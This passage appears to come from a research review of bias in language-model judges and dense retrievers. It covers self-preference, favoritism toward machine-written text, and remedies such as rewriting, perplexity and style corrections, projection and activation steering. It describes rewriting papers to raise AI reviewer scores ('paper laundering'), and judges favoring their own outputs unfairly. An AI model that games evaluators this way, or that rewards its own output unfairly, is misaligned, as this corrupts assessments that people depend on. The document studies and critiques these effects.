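The same thing happens with scientific papers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a language model rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points. The researchers call this paper laundering and attribute the gain to style rather than better science. I am less sure of the cause, because the rewriting model also received the AI reviewer's original comments and could have addressed them directly.

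Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, built a game in which players write difficult workplace emails, such as one refusing a new employee a private office. GPT-4o judged whether each email achieved its goal. Emails written by people passed 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% for Qwen 3 and 54% for Kimi K2. When models rewrote the human emails, the results usually improved.

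Their data also show how unpredictable human writing can be to a model. Qwen 3 30B had a perplexity of about 39 on people's blunt, informal emails and 16 on their other emails, but only about 2.5 on blunt emails it had written itself. Rewriting closes much of such a gap but also makes the emails more formal and empathetic, so the improvement could come from predictability or style.

Neither can be the whole explanation. If either were, a rewritten human email should do about as well as one the same model wrote from scratch. In the private-office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 40% of the time with their own emails and nearly 100% when they rewrote people's. The people must have contributed content that GPT-4o favored. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the rewritten emails were closer to the level of tact GPT-4o prefers, and they note that the advantage may be smaller with other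 judges.

Rewriting doesn't always raise scores. In the search experiment by Balog and colleagues, it slightly lowered the judge's relevance grades.

Rewriting only the human's text is a flawed remedy because someone has to know which text is human. If writers have a model rewrite their own work, those who don't use one fall further behind. Baumann and colleagues treat such rewriting as a way of gaming the judge, and for an individual author it is. Rewriting becomes a remedy only if it is applied to every candidate.

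### Would normalization work between people and machines?

No study appears to have put human and machine candidates into one style and then measured which ones a judge chose. This is the most important gap in the evidence on rewriting, because the shared preference for machine text is the largest effect in the product experiment, and this kind of normalization should be the best remedy for it.

Rewriting the candidates would probably work fairly well for product descriptions, because the human and machine versions start from the same facts and differ mostly in their prose. Where people and machines contribute different content, more of the difference between them would remain after rewriting.

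In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to tell whether the point in a sentence from a scientific review came from a person, a model or both. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the detectors scored about 90% on the original sentences and about 60% after GPT-4o had removed stylistic and rhetorical cues from the machine-written reviews.

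The reviews still differed in content. Human points drew on knowledge from outside the paper 28% of the time, compared with 2.7% for AI points, and 44.5% of the AI points were generic to the field. Zou and colleagues left the human-written reviews unchanged, so this was not a full normalization. They also tested whether a detector could identify a review's source, not which reviews a judge preferred. But a judge that prefers generic points could still favor the AI reviews after any amount of restyling.

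*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences across nine languages. Human text had more specific names, numbers and places, and more cultural detail. When the prompt described these differences, models closed the gap at least partly in over half of the cases. A rewriter shouldn't close this gap, because making two descriptions equally specific would mean inventing facts for the vaguer one or deleting them from the other.

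### What rewriting costs

Substituting two synonyms does little harm, but full rewriting can change what a text means. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave 86 student essays about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments, to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The edits changed the meaning significantly even when the models were asked only to correct grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A judge that read only the edited essay would be grading a different argument from the student's.

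Rewriting probably removes more meaning from the human-written candidates than from the machine-written ones. Abdulhai and colleagues found that all three models moved the essays in the same direction, toward a kind of text that no student had written. In the email game, the emails furthest from the models' usual tone changed the most. Machine-written candidates start near that tone, so a normalizer can leave them almost unchanged while it heavily rewrites the human ones.

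Rewriting also makes individual voices less distinct. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that 300 personal narratives became more alike in style after models revised them, and Baumann and colleagues' rewritten papers also became more similar to one another. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), rewriting changed what classifiers inferred about the writers, and the classifiers more often attributed texts by Republicans to Democrats. This may not matter for a product listing, but voice is part of what the judge is supposed to assess in a personal essay.

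Rewriting sometimes improves a text, which creates a different problem. Human raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer model-improved scientific text for clarity and excitement, though they disagreed about which version was more trustworthy or authentic. If a judge should reward clarity, normalization gives some writers credit for clarity that their own drafts lacked.

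The style chosen for the rewrite also matters, because AI reviewers can favor one style over another. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in a more confident and a more cautious version, keeping the scientific content the same. For example, the confident version might say that a problem "is" difficult, and the cautious version that it "appears" difficult. Six AI reviewers scored each version separately, and all six gave the confident version the higher score more often, between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version for 21% of the papers and only the cautious version for 2.8%.

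Whether the wording was typical of native or non-native English writers made no significant difference to any of the six, so not every feature of style needs correcting.

If a normalizer makes all candidates sound equally confident, this bias cancels in a pairwise comparison but not in single-answer grading, where the choice of common style also changes how many candidates pass. In both formats, the rewriting discards information carried by hedges. Suppose the evidence for a drug is mixed, and one answer to a medical question is that it "may help some patients" while another is that it "works". A rewriter that puts both in the same confident style removes the reason to prefer the first.

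Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. The judge can read the rewritten copies while people still read the originals, so that only the judge misses the author's voice. Small edits to every candidate would be safer than full rewriting, although Mahbub and Feng edited only the judge's own answer and leave open what happens when both answers change. Their edits also need no access to the judge's internals, unlike steering, which *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) tested. If full rewriting is used, a person should compare a sample of the copies with the originals, claim by claim, and check the human-written candidates most closely.

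## Can scoring be changed so that perplexity and style count for less?

Instead of changing the candidates, an evaluator can correct the score. If a judge gives extra points to predictable text, and someone can work out how many, they can take those points away:

corrected score = judge's score − c × log perplexity

Here c is the change in the judge's score when log perplexity rises by one. For a judge that favors predictable text, c is negative, so the correction adds points to less predictable candidates.

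If familiarity drives the preference, reducing the influence of perplexity on scores should work regardless of who wrote the text. It should leave in place any effect of recognition or labels that perplexity doesn't capture.

### How much to subtract

The hard part is finding c. In this example, people have rated four texts for quality, and the judge adds one point for each unit by which log perplexity falls below 3:

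| Text | Quality | Log perplexity | Judge's score | Corrected, c = −3 | Corrected, c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 13 | 7 |

The judge gives the two predictable texts an average of 8 points and the other two an average of 5, so regressing score on log perplexity alone gives c = −3. But two of those three points reflect quality, because the predictable texts are better on average. Using −3 makes C tie with A, although people rated A two points higher.

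A regression that also includes quality fits these scores exactly:

score = 3 + quality − log perplexity

Now c is −1, and the corrected scores rank the texts as people did. Without a separate measure of quality, the correction lowers the scores of clear writing because it is predictable.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same overlap in real data from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. Passages that annotators had marked as relevant to a query had lower perplexity than the rest of the collection.

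### Showing the judge its most biased scores

An early correction method kept quality out of the estimate by starting from human scores. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, calculated two numbers for each text:

- The likelihood score is the log of the probability the model gives the text, given the input and the task.
- The unfairness score is the judge's score minus the human score, after rescaling both to the same mean and range.

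The bias score is the rank correlation between how much the judge overrates a text and how likely the text is. A score of 1 means the judge overrates texts more the likelier they are, and a score of 0 means its errors have no such relation to likelihood.

The researchers changed the examples in the judge's prompt instead of subtracting anything. They picked eight texts on which likelihood and unfairness were both unusually high or both unusually low, replaced the judge's scores with the human ones, and used these texts as the examples. The comparison prompt had eight random examples, so only the choice of examples differed.

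| Task | Judge | Bias score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning data into sentences | GPT-3.5 | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.58 |
| Turning data into sentences | Llama 2 13B | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Correcting grammar | GPT-3.5 | 0.43 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.52 |
| Correcting grammar | Llama 2 13B | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.48 → 0.52 |

The method nearly eliminated Llama 2's bias on the first task, but the changes on the grammar task were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-3.5 kept most of its bias on both tasks, though its scores agreed more with people's, so it may have learned from the examples to score better in general rather than to give likelihood less weight.

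On the first task, GPT-3.5's bias was stronger for relevance (0.43) than for fluency (0.26). Likely wording is a reasonable sign of fluency, but it shouldn't affect a judgment of whether a sentence reports the right data. However, the likelihood score isn't divided by length, so longer texts get lower scores, and the bias score can reflect a preference for short texts.

### Source bias in search

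Researchers have tested actual subtraction mostly on search systems. A dense retriever converts a query and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks the documents by how closely their embeddings match the query's. Retrievers are usually much smaller than the language models that serve as judges, and they don't follow instructions, so results from them apply to judges only by analogy.

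In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, and called this source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result with passages that Llama 2 had rewritten. They mixed both versions into one collection and scored the ranking twice, counting only the human versions as correct and then only the machine versions. The bias is

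bias = (human score − machine score) / (average of the two) × 100%

When a retriever called ANCE ranked a set of scientific passages, the human-written versions scored 15.3 out of 100 for first place and the machine-written versions scored 24.7. This is a bias of −47%, where negative values favor machine-written text.

### Estimating the effect of perplexity

*Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributes source bias to perplexity. In one experiment, Llama 2 rewrote documents at several settings of temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. As the temperature fell, average perplexity fell and ANCE's average relevance score rose. The two had a correlation stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. Human annotators judged the original and rewritten versions equally relevant in at least 95% of the sampled cases at every temperature.

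To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers used two regressions:

perplexity = β₁ × source + remainder

relevance score = β₂ × predicted perplexity + remainder

Source is 1 for a machine-written document and 0 for a human one. The first regression predicts perplexity from source alone, and the second measures how scores follow that prediction. This should exclude differences in topic, because every human document has a machine version on the same topic. The correction then subtracts the estimated effect:

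corrected score = relevance score − β₂ × perplexity

Since source has only two values, β₂ is the average difference in score between the two versions divided by their average difference in perplexity. On general web passages, Llama 2's rewrites lowered the perplexity measure by 0.44, and β₂ for the retriever TAS-B was −0.81. The rewrites therefore scored about 0.36 points higher on average, and the correction subtracts that same amount.

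The method assumes that source affects the score only through perplexity. If the retriever scored the rewrites higher because of their vocabulary or clearer structure instead, the calculation would still attribute the whole 0.36 to perplexity. The average gap disappears on the data used for the estimate whatever caused it, so its disappearance isn't evidence that perplexity was the cause.

A better test is whether the same β₂ works elsewhere. Wang and colleagues estimated it from 128 web examples and applied it to three datasets. The table shows the bias before and after for four of the six retrievers, measured on the top three results:

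| Retriever | Web passages (DL19) | Covid research (TREC-COVID) | Scientific papers (SCIDOCS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −24 → +6 | −40 → −18 | −3 → +29 |
| ANCE | −21 → +35 | −34 → −2 | −2 → +26 |
| TAS-B | −49 → −10 | −73 → −37 | −2 → +23 |
| coCondenser | −19 → +10 | −68 → −45 | −6 → +1 |

The correction moved every retriever toward human text, often too far. On scientific papers, BERT, ANCE and TAS-B went from almost no bias to a substantial bias toward human text. On Covid research, most of the retrievers kept roughly half or more of their bias. Search quality usually fell by less than two points, but BERT's fell from 53.7 to 45.9 on Covid research.

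One reason for the overshoot is that perplexity's effect on scores varies with the retriever and dataset. BERT's β₂ was −9.3 on web passages but −2.4 on scientific papers. The effect was negative and statistically significant in only ten of the 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. For ANCE on Covid research, perplexity had no significant effect on scores, yet the ranking strongly favored machine text.

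The paper treats perplexity as having no legitimate connection to relevance, though it allows that rewritten documents may be more coherent and easier to read. It also suggests adjusting β₂ to suit the purpose, with a larger correction favoring human writers more. A search company might reasonably want that, but β₂ would then reflect a policy choice about how much to help human writers rather than a measurement of bias.

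### Is perplexity really the cause?

Two studies from 2026 dispute the perplexity explanation. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with each retriever's own encoder, the part that produces the embeddings. They then compared human and machine versions of the same passages and counted how often the more predictable version got the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the ranking, this should happen well over half the time, but it happened about half the time or less, and only 42% of the time for the retriever Contriever on scientific passages.

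To get these perplexities, they attached a word-predicting component from the original BERT model to an encoder that had since changed. A poor fit between the two would add noise and push the result toward 50%, so the test may have missed a real effect, though it is still evidence against a strong one. The temperature experiment doesn't contradict this result, because it compared averages over many documents, which can move together even when perplexity is a poor predictor for any one pair.

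Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.033 to −0.021 between perplexity and relevance scores in about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents. Perplexity thus accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in relevance scores. This is weaker evidence against an effect of perplexity than it looks, because most documents differ mainly in topic, and a tiny effect could still decide which of two versions of the same passage scores higher.

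Both studies attribute the preference to training on examples labeled for relevance. Before this training, Contriever favored human text by 20% on scientific passages and 18% on a set of general questions. After training on MS MARCO, it favored machine text by 26% and 23%. Xion and Nejdl conclude that MS MARCO training consistently shifts rankings toward machine text, but their figures are more mixed. At the top rank, seven of eight combinations of model and dataset favored machine text after training, but three of the eight had favored it more strongly before. Two of the four models also became very poor at finding scientific passages, so their preferences on those passages may not be informative.

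Huang and colleagues argue that this favoritism arises because relevant passages in MS MARCO tend to be fluent and to use slightly more specific words. Machine-written text has the same features, so a retriever that learns to score them highly will also score machine-written text highly. If this explanation is right, the favoritism comes from features that help the retriever find relevant passages, so removing it can reduce accuracy.

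Their first remedy supports this. When they trained retrievers to distinguish relevant passages only from passages relevant to other queries, fluency no longer indicated which passages were relevant. The average preference for machine text fell from 0.097 to 0.023, on a scale where 1 means machine text fills all the top five places. Search quality also fell.

Their second remedy works on a trained retriever. They average the difference between the embeddings of machine and human versions to get a direction n, scaled to length 1, and remove that direction from each document's embedding v:

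v′ = v − (v · n) n

Across five datasets, this left ANCE with 10% of its original bias and four other retrievers with 48% to 67%. It also usually worked on text by Qwen3-32B, although the direction came from Llama 2's rewrites. Unlike subtracting perplexity, it can work even if perplexity isn't the cause, since n includes anything that consistently separates the two kinds of text. But if the machine versions are consistently clearer, n also includes clarity.

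### What perplexity leaves unexplained in judges

Wataoka and colleagues' results suggest that correcting for perplexity should help somewhat when the judge is a language model. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect the correction to be incomplete. Zhou, Luo and colleagues asked judges to choose between a right and a wrong exam answer, sometimes in different languages, and tested whether perplexity explained the judges' preference for English.

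For M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for judging, preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation (the correlation squared). Some of the rest may be legitimate, because a good judge's preferences should depend mostly on which answer is right. The measurements were also noisy. GPT-4.1 had to reword each answer in the judge's usual phrasing so that unfamiliar phrasing wouldn't inflate the answer's perplexity.

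In a second, more informative comparison, the judge favored an English answer more when the rival was in Chinese than when both were in English, even at the same difference in perplexity. The researchers then compared a regression on perplexity alone with one that also included language. Adding language improved the fit most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

In the experiment, a correction for perplexity alone would have left M-Prometheus-14B with some of its language bias, so a judge can penalize a kind of text more than its perplexity explains. But the experiment compared languages, not human and machine writing, so it can't show how much favoritism toward machine text would remain after such a correction.

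### Adjusting for style directly

If judges like long answers and tidy lists, an evaluator can measure those features instead of perplexity. The usual tool is a regression on many comparisons:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A's writer − strength of B's writer + w₁ × difference in length + w₂ × difference in formatting

The evaluator estimates the weights w₁ and w₂, then calculates who would win if length and formatting were equal. Suppose Ash's descriptions beat the sellers' 77% of the time, which is log-odds of 1.2, and are 100 words longer on average. If 100 extra words add 0.8 to the log-odds, the adjusted log-odds are 0.4, and Ash would win about 60% of comparisons at equal length.

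This needs no access to the judge's internals, but it corrects only for features that someone thought to count. The problem from the four-text example also applies here. If Ash's descriptions are longer because they contain more useful facts, adjusting for length removes credit they deserve.

One can also train the judge to discount style. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) add an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone or invented authority, to the worse of two answers and train judges to still prefer the better one. They report that this reduces the biases while largely preserving the judges' general ability. Their list of 12 biases includes length, formatting and confidence, but not predictability or machine authorship, so a judge could pass tests for all 12 and still favor machine-written text.

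### Asking five questions instead of one

Yang and colleagues tried changing the question. They started with answers by 20 models to 100 requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. That threshold is narrow, since the two scorers differed by more than 0.25 on the same answer about half the time. But the results for the judges that most favored or most disfavored their own answers held up at thresholds from 0 to 0.75.

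The researchers then measured how often each judge picked its own answer over an equally good rival in both orders, and subtracted a baseline from pairs that contained none of its own answers:

self-preference = share of own answers chosen − share of designated outside answers chosen

Eight judges favored their own answers, and nine disfavored them. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest self-preference, at 30.7 points, choosing its own answers 74.1% of the time compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −22.9 points.

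As defined, the baseline can't remove a general preference for a style, although the paper argues that it does. Every outside pair counts twice, with each answer in turn as the designated one, so the baseline is always half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that never changes its verdict when the order changes has a baseline of 50%, whatever style it prefers. If it prefers lists, and so picks its own list-filled answers 80% of the time, it will show 30 points of self-preference that come entirely from style.

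One remedy is to prompt the judge to compare the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing. In four judges with high self-preference, this cut the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so if the average weights the four judges equally, the bias of the other three fell by only about 19% on average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first was less effective and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

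Asking separate questions leaves the text's wording, perplexity and claims unchanged, so the judge can still recognize the text, find it predictable or agree with it. Yang and colleagues suggest that a pleasing style creates a good overall impression, and that separate questions keep this impression from deciding the whole judgment. That is plausible for style, and perhaps for predictability if predictable text feels better to the judge. There is less reason to expect an effect on shared belief, because a judge that believes a wrong answer will also choose it when asked about accuracy.

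The experiment can't confirm this. The paper describes a majority vote over the five choices, but the printed prompt allows only a single letter based on overall quality, so nobody can check whether the judge made five separate choices. Having the judge write them down could help identify the cause. A judge that prefers its own style should favor its own text most on clarity, while one that rewards its own authorship might favor it on all five.

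The score could also fall because verdicts became less stable. If half of LongCat-Flash-Chat's consistent verdicts started to change with the order of the answers, its two shares would drop to about 37% and 22%, and its self-preference would halve without any change in whose answers it favored when its verdicts were consistent. The researchers found that the judges could still identify clearly better answers, but to check for this effect they would need to report how often verdicts flipped on the nearly equal pairs.

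### When token probabilities aren't available

Calculating perplexity requires the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a text it is reading. Many commercial services don't provide these, even if they provide probabilities for the tokens the model writes. Asking a judge model the same question repeatedly can show how consistently it prefers one text to another, but not how predictable either text is to the model.

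The common substitute is another model's perplexity. Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2 13B's probabilities for GPT-3.5, and Wang and colleagues used BERT's for all six retrievers. This can work for a preference that models share, because machine text is generally more predictable than human text whichever model measures it. Huang and colleagues found this with both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B.

Correcting scores for perplexity works badly against own-model preference when the perplexity is measured with a model other than the judge. Suppose Ash is the judge and its probabilities are hidden, so an evaluator measures perplexity with Cedar. Cedar assigns slightly lower perplexity to its own kettle description than to Ash's, so the correction takes more points from Cedar's description. This increases Ash's advantage over Cedar, which the correction was meant to reduce.

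If the evaluator has human scores and knows who wrote each text, a simpler option is to estimate how much the judge inflates its scores for its own text, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues do, and subtract that amount. This works whether the inflation comes from recognition, predictability or style. It can't help with an anonymous product description or résumé, because the evaluator doesn't know whether the judge wrote it.

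## Can a model be trained or steered to stop recognizing its own text?

When an evaluator can't tell which candidates the judge wrote, it may help to train or steer the judge to stop recognizing its own text. In the kettle example, Ash picks its own description 8 points more often than Birch picks it. If those points come from Ash recognizing its own prose, suppressing that recognition should remove them. The preference for Ash's description that Birch and Cedar also show should not shrink unless models favor other machines' text because they mistake it for their own.

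### Teaching models to recognize their own summaries

The idea that recognition causes the preference comes mainly from Panickssery and colleagues, who in 2024 changed how well models recognized their own text and measured the effect on their preferences. They took 1,000 news articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include human-written summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize them. Each model then saw its own summary paired with one of the same article by a person or another model. One prompt asked which summary it had written, and another asked which it preferred. The score on each question was the probability the model gave its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair.

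Before any training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human-written ones, and they also favored their own most strongly in that comparison.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on examples from 500 articles to answer the authorship question with "1" or "2". On the remaining 500 articles, both models recognized their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Their preference for those summaries rose roughly linearly with recognition. Training on one news collection also raised both recognition and preference on the other.

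As a check, the researchers trained copies of the models on tasks unrelated to authorship: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. These models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference, so when recognition was low after one of these tasks, preference was low too.

### Did recognition cause the preference?

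Panickssery and colleagues present the linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as evidence of a causal effect, but accept that it isn't proof. Some of the points almost had to fall where they did, because a model that always answers "1" or answers at random averages 0.5 on both the recognition and preference questions.

That assumes a habit learned on one question carries over to the other, which is likely because the two prompts are nearly identical. Both show an article and two summaries and ask for a "1" or a "2". The experiment's main weakness is that a model that has learned to pick its own summary when asked which one it wrote may keep picking it when asked which one it prefers.

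This explanation fits GPT-3.5's answers but not Llama 2's. Across the XSUM pairs, the rank correlation between GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary and its preference for that summary rose from 0.41 before training to 0.74 after training on the 500 XSUM articles. Llama 2's correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

Training also made the models more confident, which can change both scores without changing any choice. A model that picks its own summary in 70% of pairs scores 0.54 if it gives whichever summary it picks a probability of 0.6, and 0.66 if it gives that summary 0.9.

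Familiarity is another possible explanation. Training may have taught the models to rely more on predictability, which is a good clue to authorship, even though it rewarded only the final "1" or "2" and so didn't directly teach them to predict their own summaries better. If they then favored predictable text as well, recognition and preference would rise together without either causing the other. Measuring how strongly each model's preferences correlated with perplexity before and after training would help test this.

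Preference could also cause apparent self-recognition, if models claim to have written whatever they think is good. Panickssery and colleagues ruled out one version of this by showing that training had not improved the models' summaries. Judges slightly preferred the summaries that the models wrote before training. But a model can still use quality as a clue when it guesses who wrote a text.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that models asked to identify their own text often pick the text they judge better. They tested up to 21 models and compared each model's accuracy with its human ratings on Chatbot Arena. Models recognized their own text well against lower-rated rivals, but did worse than chance against much higher-rated ones. When the models chose between two texts, how often they claimed their own text explained 61% to 89% of the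 variation in how often they called it better, depending on the kind of text.

Quality is only part of the explanation. The researchers estimated that, against a rival with exactly the same rating, 21 of 23 model configurations would still pick out their own text more than half the time. They also found that models generally recognize their own text more easily when it is paired with another text than when it is shown alone. This helps explain why Panickssery and colleagues reported much better recognition than Bai and colleagues, who showed models one text at a time.

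The preference itself is also in doubt, since it reversed for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 under the later control by Roytburg and colleagues.

### Training a judge to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues also fine-tuned three models to pick out their own text and then had them rank many models' answers to the 805 requests in AlpacaEval, a standard chatbot test. This is a better test of causation because a habit of answering "1" or "2" is less likely to carry over to a ranking. After training on pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. But Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions.

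St. Amand and colleagues then trained two models to claim text they hadn't written, reasoning that a model's preference would shift to that text only if the preference depended on authorship. GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim Qwen's text and afterwards ranked it 1.14 places higher. Qwen learned to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B and then ranked it 0.33 places higher. A fixed liking for the model's own familiar prose can't explain these shifts, because another model wrote the text that moved up.

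The experiment needs one more control. The training taught GPT-OSS both that Qwen's text was its own and that Qwen's text was the right answer. Researchers could train another copy to pick out Qwen's text as the work of "author 7". If that copy also ranked Qwen's text about a place higher, the preference would not depend on the judge thinking that the text was its own.

These experiments raised or redirected recognition, but a remedy has to lower it. Lowering recognition may not remove the preference, even if raising recognition strengthens it, because the text's predictability or style may be enough to sustain it. Mahbub and Feng's synonym edits lowered both recognition and harmful self-preference, but they also made the text less predictable, which may itself have reduced the preference.

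### How steering works

Steering changes a model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it. As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in each of its layers. To find a direction for "I wrote this", a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run the model on texts it wrote and texts by others, and record the activations in one layer.
2. Average the activations for each group and subtract the second average from the first. The difference, v, is the steering vector.
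3. While the model does a new task, add a multiple of v to its activations h in that layer, so that h′ = h + αv.

A positive α makes the model more likely to claim a text as its own, and a negative α makes it more likely to deny writing it. The researcher can also remove v with the same projection that Huang and colleagues used to correct search systems.

Suppose a model has only two activations per token. They average (3, 1) for the model's own texts and (1, 1) for others, so the difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. If a new text has activations (2.5, 4), steering with α = −2 changes them to (0.5, 4), and removing the vector changes them to (0, 4). Both leave the second number, which might represent the topic, unchanged. In a real model, the vector may also represent other features, such as tone, and steering would change those too.

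Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, built such a vector from 290 pairs of texts, one by Llama 3 8B and one by a person. They used only pairs in which the model had attributed both texts correctly. At the best settings, in layers 14 to 16, adding the vector made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any. Steering also affected answers to open questions. Llama answered "I think that I wrote this!" about a passage on election lawsuits that it had attributed to a journalist without steering.

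Removing the vector is closer to the proposed remedy, but it had a weaker effect. When the vector was removed just before the model answered, the model claimed authorship less than 30% of the time, down from about 50%, across its own texts and those written by people. A model that denies authorship more often isn't necessarily worse at telling the two apart.

They also removed the vector from the model's activations as it read the texts. This made the model less confident in the right answer in 53% to 58% of trials, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the removal had no effect. Most of the information that Llama uses to recognize its text apparently lies outside this direction. Since G. and Lindsey found separate mechanisms for explicit and implicit recognition, a model that denies writing a text may still implicitly recognize it as its own.

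Ackerman and Panickssery measured claims of authorship and didn't ask the steered model which text was better, so their results can't show whether steering would have changed its preference.

### Steering the verdict itself

*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) tested how steering affects a model's verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own XSUM summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided which were better. The researchers sorted Llama's verdicts into three groups: unjustified votes for its own summaries, justified votes for its own summaries, and votes for GPT-3.5's summaries that the panel agreed with.

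The steering vectors came from the judge's verdicts, not from its claims of authorship. One method averaged activations as described above, contrasting unbiased verdicts with biased ones. The other adjusted a vector step by step until it made the desired verdict likely. Both act directly on the preference, so even complete success wouldn't show that recognition caused it.

The researchers compared steering with two alternatives. One was a prompt that warned the judge about its bias. The other was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to be more likely to give the better of two responses and less likely to give the worse. The panel's verdict served as the better response.

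The table gives the share of verdicts that each method reversed. The last column applies those shares to a hypothetical set of 100 pairs. The judge starts with 20 unjustified votes for its own text, 40 justified votes for its own text and 40 correct votes for the rival's, so 80 of its verdicts are correct.

| Method | Unjustified votes for itself (should change) | Justified votes for itself (should stay) | Correct votes for the rival (should stay) | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
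|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 49% | 11% | 8% | 82 |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 55 |
| Optimized vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 61 |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% | 54 |
| Optimized vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% | 20 |

The averaged vector achieved the paper's headline result of 97% mostly by making the judge vote for GPT-3.5, which replaced the judge's mistakes in its own favor with different ones. With authors hidden, the steered judge chose GPT-3.5's summary in 97% of the cases where it had wrongly chosen its own, and in 87% of the cases where it had rightly chosen its own. The optimized vector also introduced mistakes, reversing about half of the good verdicts of both kinds.

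Preference training corrected half as many biased votes but spoiled far fewer correct verdicts. Whether it helps overall depends on how common biased votes are. It would spoil more verdicts than it corrected if fewer than about one in six verdicts were unjustified votes for the model's own text, assuming the two kinds of correct verdict are equally common.

The warning corrected none of the biased votes. According to the published figures, it reversed nearly all the good verdicts, including 100% of justified votes and 88% of correct votes for the rival. That is hard to believe, and the figures may instead be the shares it left unchanged. Either way, the warning failed, as did the instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*.

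When people checked 283 of the panel's decisions, they agreed with 80% of them overall but with only 44% in the unjustified group, whose verdicts the methods were supposed to correct. By their judgment, Llama had been right in more than half of the cases in that group, and steering made it wrong.

### Did the bias vanish or become a shared taste?

A judge trained on a panel's verdicts can also learn the panel's preferences. If the panel prefers machine-written prose, this training could reduce the judge's preference for its own model's text while strengthening its preference for machine-written text in general.

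*Beyond the Surface* may have produced a similar effect by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of conversations, UltraChat-200k. When each model judged its own answers against the other's, the DBG score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen.

The paper attributes the starting scores to the Instruct versions of the models, but then gives those versions different scores, 6.1 for Llama and 7.6 for Qwen. The starting scores therefore probably belong to the base models, which had no assistant training. If so, some of Llama's drop from 10.5 may only mean that it guessed less after training. Comparing against the Instruct versions is fairer, and gives differences of 4 points for Llama and 6.5 for Qwen.

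The bias may persist despite those lower scores. Suppose each Instruct model adds 0.6 points to answers in its own style and nothing to answers in the other's. After training on the same conversations, both models write in the UltraChat style and add 0.6 points to any answer in that style. Each judge now gives the bonus to both candidates, so it cancels out and the DBG score falls to zero. A person who writes in another style would still be at a 0.6-point disadvantage.

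Without human-written candidates or human judges, the experiment can't distinguish a shared taste among the models from a real reduction in bias. The researchers expected that common training might make the models' answers more similar and align their judgments. They could test for this by adding human-written answers and comparing the judges' choices with people's.

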